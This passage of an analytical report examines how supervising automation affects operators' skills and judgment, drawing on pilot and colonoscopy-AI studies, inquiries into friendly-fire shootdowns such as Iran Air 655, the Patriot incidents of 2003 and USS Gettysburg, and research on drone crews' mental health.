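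The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On the approach to the airport with neither aid, they missed 3 of 48 assigned speeds and none of 48 assigned altitudes. During the earlier arrival phase, they missed 5 of 48 altitudes, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. That difference was not statistically significant, but a moderate decline can easily go undetected in a study of 16 people.

The pilots had more serious trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding which navigational step came next. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of such failures, then gave the pilot a false heading and a false altitude, which the pilot could discover by checking other instruments. In another test, every airspeed reading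 was wrong in the same way, so comparing the readings could not reveal the fault. A weapon supervisor faces a similar problem when several displays show the same mistaken track.

When asked at intervals, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent of the time when flying by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Active monitoring may preserve skill, but pilots who are better at these tasks may also find it easier to stay interested.

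Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had always flown without automation. Their results are consistent with a loss of mental skills, but the researchers didn't observe the loss itself. They had also told the copilot, who worked for them, not to point out problems, so a normal crew of two might have noticed more.

A larger study of hand-flying had less reassuring results. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul crews. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. In a 2010 study that Casner and colleagues cite, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues also found that pilots of highly automated aircraft flew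 better by hand if they had done more hand-flying recently.

These findings are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. A pilot can stay within such limits and still fly less smoothly than before. However, neither study on recent practice isolates the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots use automation heavily, but they also make fewer landings, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may be more talented as well as more practised.

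### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known recent study of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, before and after four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen.

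The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to allow time for doctors to get used to it.

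| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom unaided doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

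The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that their skills were unlikely to change much in three months. They use this to rule out a general drift in skill, but it also counts against deskilling in the ordinary sense of forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. They suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

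Lack of practice is an even less likely explanation, because nearly half of the examinations after AI was introduced were done without it. If the doctors did get worse, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average, but in this study the rate with AI was below the earlier unaided rate, though the difference was not statistically significant after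 adjustment. This gives his warning some support, because a new group of patients with fewer adenomas would lower detection both with and without AI, although worse work by the doctors could do so too.

Chance may also have exaggerated the decline. It was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and a more ordinary three months tends to follow an unusually good three months, with or without new technology. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

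*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline over three years at a single centre, where half of the examination rooms had AI. The analysis compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matched so that the patients were similar. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25 percent improved even in examinations without AI, where the others showed no significant change.

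This study is useful evidence against deskilling because it covered a longer period than the Polish one, but it does not refute the Polish result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls it robust evidence but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. Neither study followed a comparable group of doctors who never used AI. The doctors at Okumura's centre might have improved even faster without it, and the Polish doctors might have declined anyway.

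### The military evidence

Research on soldiers mostly concerns simpler skills. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) wrote that performance of many procedures declines significantly within a few weeks without practice, citing Army riflemen, astronauts and chemical operators. Arthur and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who kept practising how to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun after first mastering the task forgot less. They also cite military reservists as a typical case of people who may train only once or twice a year and then have to perform with little refresher training.

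Assembling a machine gun has little in common with deciding whether a radar track is an airliner. No published study seems to have tested air defence, drone or fire-control operators without their automation both before and after a year or more of supervising it. The armed services may have such data in their simulator records. The assessment of "essential warfighter skills" in the Senate's defence bill would be a good reason to examine those records.

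The US Navy has acted on the worry without such data. Because an enemy might jam or disable satellite navigation, its academy in 2015 resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, a subject it had dropped in the late 1990s. The Navy evidently considered a manual backup worth the teaching time, but its decision is not evidence of how well an officer who learned the method at 20 can use it at 30.

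Currency rules, which limit how long a person can go without practice, are a common way to prevent skill loss. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots may still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but may no longer fly on instruments after six months. Such rules prevent skill loss better in people who have stopped working than in people who supervise automation. A radar operator who watches automatic labels every day would never exceed a limit on days since her last shift, even if she had not identified an aircraft by herself for three years. A useful rule for her would have to count the aircraft she identifies unaided.

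### Decay, missing skills and replacement

People often use "deskilling" for three different changes. An operator may lose a skill, never acquire it, or replace it with skill at supervising the machine. All three can produce the same low score on a test without automation, but they need different remedies.

Manual practice is a suitable remedy when operators lose a skill they had already learned. General research on skill decay supports this, as does the finding that pilots who had practiced recently flew more precisely, but none of the aviation studies randomly assigned pilots to different practice schedules. Inside Science reports that Casner's team recommends extra practice in flight or in simulators, and that some airlines encourage pilots to turn off the automation occasionally.

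Practice has to exercise the skill that is at risk. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. This exercises manual control, but the computer still calculates where the aircraft should go. Only two said they at least sometimes turned off the flight director as well. Similarly, a radar operator who fires manually at a target the computer has labelled is not practising identification. She needs exercises with the labels hidden, and someone has to tell her afterwards what each track was.

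The natural remedy for operators who would otherwise never acquire the skill is to train them before they use automation. Casner's study is encouraging because its pilots, who had learned to fly without modern aids, kept their hand-flying skill through years of automated flight. But the study included no pilots who had learned with automation from the start, so it can't show how much the early training helped. The colonoscopy studies can't show this either, because the Polish doctors were all highly experienced and Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices. Budzyń and colleagues say that evidence about less experienced doctors remains scarce.

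Bainbridge's concern that the second generation of plant operators would lack the manual skills of the first applies to armed forces too. If a unit's operators learned to read radar before automatic labels arrived, tests of that unit are weak evidence of how it will perform once those operators have left.

Replacement may need no remedy if nobody will have to use the old skill again. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". When AI reliably marks growths, doctors can spend less effort searching each picture and more on exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about the growths they find. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend scheduling work without AI and separately recording how well doctors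 perform with and without it.

A misleading system matters more for a weapon supervisor than an absent one, because she has to notice that a label is wrong before she can respond. When the labels vanish, she knows that she has to identify aircraft herself, and she can hold fire or call for help if there is time. Drills with the automation switched off don't teach supervisors to notice wrong labels, because trainees know about the failure in advance. Failure drills teach this skill if instructors leave the system running and insert a wrong label, preferably one that several displays repeat. The evidence for these drills is promising but limited. Bahner's spacecraft experiment supports them, but it was small and did not test whether the effect lasted through months of correct advice.

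An armed service could test these remedies in its own simulators by randomly assigning crews to normal supervision, supervision with regular manual practice, or supervision with failure drills. After a year, it would measure the share of planted errors each group catches. If one group caught 80 percent and another 60 percent, the service would need about 80 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, assuming the results are independent. A force with dozens of crews could do this. Testing whether new recruits fail to acquire a skill would take longer, because one group would have to learn the job without automation from the start.

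### Has anyone measured moral skill?

No published study appears to have tested people's moral skill before and after a long period of supervising automation. The meta-analyses cover tasks scored for speed or accuracy, and in the studies of pilots and doctors, the pilots had to find the correct heading and the doctors had to find the adenoma. Vallor's claim about moral deskilling therefore remains untested by these methods.

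The three-month experiment with US cadets and a robot adviser suggests that a study can run long enough to test for loss of moral skill, but it did not measure that skill at the start, so it could not detect a loss. A better study would give operators realistic scenarios every year, some with a moral problem that nobody points out, such as a rescue team approaching a target. Researchers could count how many operators notice the problem and how many object when a superior wants to continue.

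It is easier to score whether an operator notices the rescue team than whether they decide correctly what to do about it, because experienced officers may disagree about the right decision. An operator who gives good answers in a simulator also might still not refuse a real order.

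## What accident investigations found

Accident inquiries come closer than any simulator to showing how an operator behaves with a live weapon during what may be a real attack, because investigators can often compare the recorded data with the crew's testimony. This helps them tell whether the crew believed wrong information or misread correct information. Most of the public evidence concerns American ships and missile batteries that fired on the wrong aircraft in 1988, 2003 and 2024.

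### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down and killed all 290 people aboard.

The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had largely correct data on Iran Air Flight 655. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the plane was climbing in a civilian air corridor while the crew believed it was descending at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The airliner was also transmitting a civilian identification code. Sailors in the ship's control room reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the data recorders do not show that code, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down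 Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles launched at the aircraft when it was about 9 miles away. Fogarty put its speed at 400 to 475 mph, so it could have reached the ship in 68 to 81 seconds, which left Rogers little time to ask for the readings again.

Too much trust in machines does not by itself explain this case, because the Vincennes's computer showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. Fogarty attributed the crew's misreading partly to stress, and the sailors seem to have interpreted new data to fit their early belief that a fighter was coming. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, which was not fighting the gunboats, tracked the same aircraft, judged it non-hostile and turned to other things seconds before the Vincennes fired.

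The crew's errors also reached the public. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the plane had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's report contradicted all three claims.

Correct data can still be hard to read. *Machine Failing* (2024), which compares this case with the 2003 Patriot shootings and two other failures, argues that software choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk, although people made mistakes too. The government's response partly supports this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices that display critical information on approaching targets and give Aegis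 operators psychological tests to check that they were ready for combat.

The covering letters of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) include an instruction to withdraw an administrative censure, and nobody faced discipline.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery destroyed the aircraft, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

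The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying directly at them. They checked the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

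The computer classified missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The identification friend or foe (IFF) check did not correct the Tornado's misclassification. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had found it working before engine start, and a missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem. The Patriot battery could send an encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler check that all coalition aircraft used. The investigation board counted the missing codes as a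 contributory factor, but if the Tornado's IFF had no power, it might not have answered the simpler challenge either.

The crew also lacked outside information. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

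Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The board listed eight contributory factors, which also included the aircraft's route and misleading instructions for flying without IFF. Its public summary does not single out any operator for blame.

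The crew checked the computer's label with an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, so this was not simply automation bias. But the check was weak evidence, because friendly aircraft with faulty equipment fail to answer a challenge, as missiles do.

### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. Batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed in April, when a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

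Electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system showed as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

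Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The standby procedure was supposed to put a person back in charge of firing. In practice, it gave the director a control that appeared only to prepare the batteries but actually allowed them to fire. The US directive's 2023 rule on interfaces addresses this kind of confusion.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley disagreed because he thought the board was judging with hindsight and that both Patriot crews had done what the Army trained them to do. By his account, the director comes close to being a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure he had little chance to control.

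In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. This led the pilot to take the battery's radar for an enemy missile system and fire on it, though nobody died.

### Small error rates and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed all three incidents. It found that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the radar aircraft shared much less information than people assumed. Finally, it criticized Patriot's largely automatic way of working, its displays and its software as unsuited to this war.

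Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriots defended. Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew over 4,500 sorties for every hostile missile, a ratio that the board rounded to 4,000 to 1.

Suppose the software labels every hostile missile correctly and wrongly labels a fraction f of friendly flights as missiles. The share of its "missile" labels that are correct is then

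9 / (9 + 41,000 × f)

| Friendly flights mislabelled | Number of false labels | Share of "missile" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 96% |

If the software mislabels 1 in 1,000 friendly flights as missiles, an automatic mode that fired on every "missile" label would destroy 41 friendly aircraft and stop nine missiles. A crew that sees a "missile" label and knows nothing else should therefore think the object is more than four times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile.

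The real results were better than that but show the same effect. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one per 20,500 flights. But they made only 11 engagements, so 18 percent of their targets were friendly.

Using many batteries increases the danger because each one can mislabel the same aircraft. The board counted about 60 batteries and estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If every battery had observed every flight, an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three false labels in about 2.5 million observations.

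The same software could work well in a different war. If 1,000 hostile missiles arrived among 1,000 friendly flights, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one false label and 1,000 correct ones. Patriot's engineers adapted the engagement logic of its automatic mode from a system designed for that kind of attack. This was Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down the first missiles of a nuclear war. Crews who practise mainly against mass attacks may therefore learn to expect that labels are nearly always right, but crews in Iraq had reason to doubt a label even when the software's error rate was low.

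The board recommended fixing the friend-or-foe identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions. More operator control would require new software, displays and training.

### Drills and judgment

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, doubts that giving operators more control will help much unless they have far more expertise. He worked with Patriot and other air defence systems for over 35 years and led the Army's study of human factors in the 2003 accidents.

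Hawley traces the problem to choices made long before the war. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the automatic mode. Crews needed that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Hawley thinks Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and trained them less.

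Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but he could not persuade the developers of the system and its training. After the 2003 accidents, the general commanding the Army's air defence centre asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that people are very poor at supervising an automated system and stepping in when necessary, and that expecting them to do so reliably is in many respects unreasonable.

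The training made this worse. An Army board criticised its emphasis on "rote drills", in which crews carried out set procedures and passed if they reached the prescribed result. A crew can become very fast at such drills without ever having to decide that the computer is wrong. According to Hawley, the crews, like the software they supervised, handled familiar situations well and ambiguous ones badly. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

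The accidents are better evidence that crews never acquired skills than that they lost them. Hawley mentions that operators can lose proficiency when they rarely control a system directly. But the Patriot operators of 2003 received only brief training, and Army personnel practices moved people out of the role before they became truly proficient.

Hawley recommends that crews start by assuming that a system makes mistakes, then learn from experience when they can trust it. He wants hands-on training with difficult cases that stretch operators' understanding. He also wants developers to test the division of work between people and machine early enough to redesign it, which he says military purchasing rarely allows.

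Hawley considers it prudent to use the automatic mode where the threat calls for it. Operators who intervene too often could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack, so distrust of the automation can also kill people.

### What lasted after 2003

The strictest change came after the second shooting, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. This protected friendly aircraft, but permission can take longer to get than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so the change in effect removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriots needed to stop. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

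The Army also added oversight to the sequence of engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors began teaching operators how to query the system to confirm or reject its labels. The most important change, according to Hawley, was the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right.

He thought the Army had changed its rules but had not fixed the shortage of expertise. It had not lengthened training substantially, most of the new material was added to an old curriculum, and operators still left the job too soon. In tests of software upgrades, crews kept making the same sorts of mistakes, especially when an exercise presented something new and unscripted.

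Hawley's judgment deserves weight because he gave his warning in 1992, before the accidents. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the warning had "predicted everything" that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But *Patriot Wars* is a personal account with few measurements of crews' performance, and it covers events only up to early 2017. Hawley also says that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error much better than their timing or number.

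### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two aviators had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been launching drones and cruise missiles at the ships. The Gettysburg's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system had tagged the returning jets as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew took the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles.

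Much of the equipment that should have corrected this mistake was unreliable. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that IFF on the Gettysburg had failed repeatedly in several ways, and that the people on watch did not know it was not working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land. A radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.

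The crew also lacked practice with the rest of the carrier group. In the 45 days before the shooting, the Gettysburg had spent only seven with the group, whose air defence it commanded. It had not taken part in planning that day's strikes. One official in the group complained that their joint exercises left no time to repeat anything that had gone wrong.

After the shooting began, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks on a contact reported as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship had fired its two missiles within about a minute of each other, so even a much quicker order might have come too late to protect the second jet.

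Automation contributed to this incident by giving the crew a faulty picture. The ship's captain decided to fire, and no automatic mode chose the targets. The investigators held that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and had not raised concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

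The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (people challenging a mistake). It does not mention IFF or software. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the accident to correct Aegis deficiencies. The omission gives readers of the summary too little reason to suspect that technical faults contributed to the accident.

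The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025 and introduced 15 training initiatives. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units. The released version conceals many of the conclusions, so it is hard to judge whether the new training addresses them. It is too early to know whether the training will last.

### Kuwait, March 2026

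The most comparable shooting since then occurred on 2 March 2026, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. US Central Command initially attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had mistaken the jets for enemy aircraft and fired a missile at each, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). The Journal's three sources knew the investigation's early findings, but Reuters could not confirm the account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*.

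*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service has since listed the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire. If the newspaper is right, a pilot selected the targets himself, and his missiles were probably semi-autonomous. According to the account, Kuwaiti forces were on the highest alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar. The account does not specify whether software suggested that label, so the case cannot yet be used as evidence about automation.

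The opposite error had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait a day earlier, on 1 March, when an Iranian drone struck Port Shuaiba. Radar had not detected the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Army investigators assigned no blame and recommended no discipline.

The drone that attacked Port Shuaiba never appeared on a screen, so a supervisor could not have intervened. The attack is therefore evidence about sensors, not about conscience or skill. It does show what air defence crews fear when they see an unknown track, and why a rule that slows firing, such as the one the Air Force imposed on Patriot, could let a real attack through.

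### When distrust would have helped

Telling crews to trust their machines less would not have prevented all of these shootings.

| Case | Information the crew had | What might have prevented the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Largely correct | Reading the data correctly and believing them |
| Patriot and Tornado | Wrong label, no IFF reply | Doubting the label and having a wider picture to test it against |
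| Patriot and F/A-18 | False missile track | Knowing that "ready" would make a launcher fire |
| Gettysburg | Friendly jets tagged "unknown" | Knowing that IFF had failed, or asking where the jets were |

General scepticism about machine output might have helped the operators in the Tornado and Gettysburg incidents, but it could have made things worse on the Vincennes in 1988, where the sailors already believed something that contradicted their data. Laboratory experiments on automation bias usually measure whether people adopt a machine's wrong answer, so they don't cover accidents like the Vincennes.

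The inquiries offer even less evidence about moral disengagement. Their public findings cover what crews saw, knew and did, but not whether supervising a machine made anyone feel less responsible for killing. Self-protection explains the shots well enough. The Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit them, and Carlucci and Crowe said the Vincennes crew would not take chances with their ship's safety. Moral disengagement might still have made someone less careful when checking a track, but investigators would have had to ask about it to find out.

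### Vetoes nobody counted

Inquiries begin because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often supervisors succeed. The two wrongful Patriot shootings would mean that crews caught none of the software's errors if it mislabelled only two friendly flights as missiles, but 95 percent of them if it mislabelled 40. The Defense Science Board's summary gives the number of flights and engagements but not how many false labels crews rejected.

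The case of the USS Sides is a rare public record of a crew correctly judging that an aircraft was not a threat. The record exists only because another ship shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, and the shootdown was investigated.

Knowing the outcome also makes the right decision look easier than it was. A missing IFF reply seems like a weak reason to shoot once everyone knows the aircraft was a Tornado. Investigators can reduce this bias by giving other trained crews the original data without the outcome and seeing how many fire. If most fire, replacing the people involved is unlikely to prevent another accident.

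Secrecy is another problem. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, the British document is a six-page summary, and the Navy blacked out much of the Gettysburg investigation. Armed forces also mostly investigate themselves, and they may find it easier to blame a captain than a weapon they intend to keep buying. The British inquiry is somewhat reassuring because it criticized both an ally's weapon and the RAF's own faulty IFF.

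The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's defence bill could provide some of the missing figures. To measure how well supervisors perform, it would have to include every label that a crew rejected, rightly or wrongly, and what the object turned out to be.

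## Surveys, clinical studies and testimony of crews

Accident investigators seldom ask crews whether they felt responsible for killing. Military doctors and psychologists have come closer to asking drone crews this, especially after press reports of "war stress" among American drone pilots began to appear in 2008. But they have mostly measured distress, which is a poor guide to whether crew members felt morally responsible when they fired.

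Most of this research concerns the Predator and the Reaper, two armed American drones. Each has a pilot, a mission intelligence coordinator, and a sensor operator, who works the cameras and guides the missile. American crews usually work from bases in the United States and watch the results of their strikes on high-definition video.

### What crews report

*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2012 survey of US Air Force drone crews and compares the results with those of a similar survey from 2010. One questionnaire covered general distress, such as worry, anger and trouble with other people, and another covered symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge.

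| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew members who took part | 670 | 1,094 |
| Estimated response rate | 39% | 49% |
| High distress | about 20% | 10.72% |
| High PTSD symptoms | 5% | 1.57% |
| Worked evening or night shifts | 43% | 82% |

For comparison, an estimated 12 to 17 percent of soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan had high PTSD symptoms. In 2010, the share was 2 percent among airmen in non-combat jobs at the same base as some of the drone crews.

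The fall between the two surveys is hard to interpret. The Air Force had given some units their own psychologists and made shifts more predictable, which may have helped. But researchers visited the squadrons with paper forms in 2010 and crews answered online in 2012, so Chappelle and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two years.

Half of the crew members did not answer the 2012 survey, and they may have differed from those who did. If high PTSD symptoms were three times as common among them, the true rate for all crews would have been about 3.2 percent, twice the reported figure. The survey was anonymous, which should have encouraged honesty, but crew members may still have feared for their careers or security clearances.

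When asked for their main sources of stress, crews named staff shortages, long hours, rotating shifts and extra administrative work. Nobody listed combat. This suggests that killing was not what troubled most of them from day to day. However, the invitation had told them that the results would help their leaders understand the sources of distress, which gave them a reason to name problems their leaders could fix. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about four times as likely to have high PTSD symptoms, but only 17 people had such symptoms, so this estimate is very imprecise. Longer hours also mean more time watching violent footage, so the effects of workload and combat are hard to separate.

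### What medical records show

Medical records don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. In the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013), Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They counted new mental health diagnoses and counselling for problems such as marital trouble, as recorded between October 2003 and December 2011.

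Drone pilots had 25.0 of these outcomes per 1,000 person-years (equivalent to 1,000 people followed for one year), compared with 15.9 for the other pilots, so their unadjusted rate was 57 percent higher. But 27 percent of the drone pilots had a mental health record before follow-up began, compared with 16 percent of the other pilots, and the drone pilots had also deployed more often. After Otto and Webber adjusted for these differences and for age and time in service, the drone pilots' rate was only 10 percent higher. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 10 percent lower to 50 percent higher, so the study does not show that the two jobs carry equal risk.

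Most of the drone pilots had earlier deployed as pilots of crewed aircraft. Only 82 had flown nothing but drones and never deployed, too few for Otto and Webber to analyse separately. The study therefore mostly compares pilots who had moved to drones with pilots who had stayed with crewed aircraft, and it cannot isolate the effect of fighting only remotely.

Pilots also have a strong reason to hide their symptoms. The Air Force immediately grounds a pilot who receives a mental health diagnosis. The pilot can lose flight pay, and typically has to be free of symptoms and off medication for six months to a year before applying to fly again.

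Air Force records up to June 2019 show different results for drone pilots and the rest of the crew. After adjustment for age, sex, race and deployments, pilots had less than half the rate of mental health and behavioural problems of airmen in other jobs. Sensor operators and intelligence coordinators had about the same overall rate as other airmen, but 32 percent more PTSD diagnoses. Pilots go through stricter medical selection, so they may be more resilient. They may also report fewer problems than crewmates who watched the same strikes.

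Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, found a lower risk of PTSD among drone operators than among other enlisted soldiers. They followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers, including 2,856 drone operators, from 2012 to 2014. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 percent of the operators and 6.87 percent of the others. The operators were younger and had less combat experience, but their risk was still 34 percent lower after adjustment for these and other differences.

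The operators were also 35 percent less likely to take a PTSD screening questionnaire, which could mean they had fewer symptoms or were less willing to seek help. Army drones mostly do reconnaissance, although some carry missiles, and the study treated all operators as one group. The study therefore provides little information about those who killed people. Nelson and colleagues also cite a later Air Force survey in which 6.2 percent of drone operators met the symptom criteria for PTSD, so the low figure from 2012 may not be typical.

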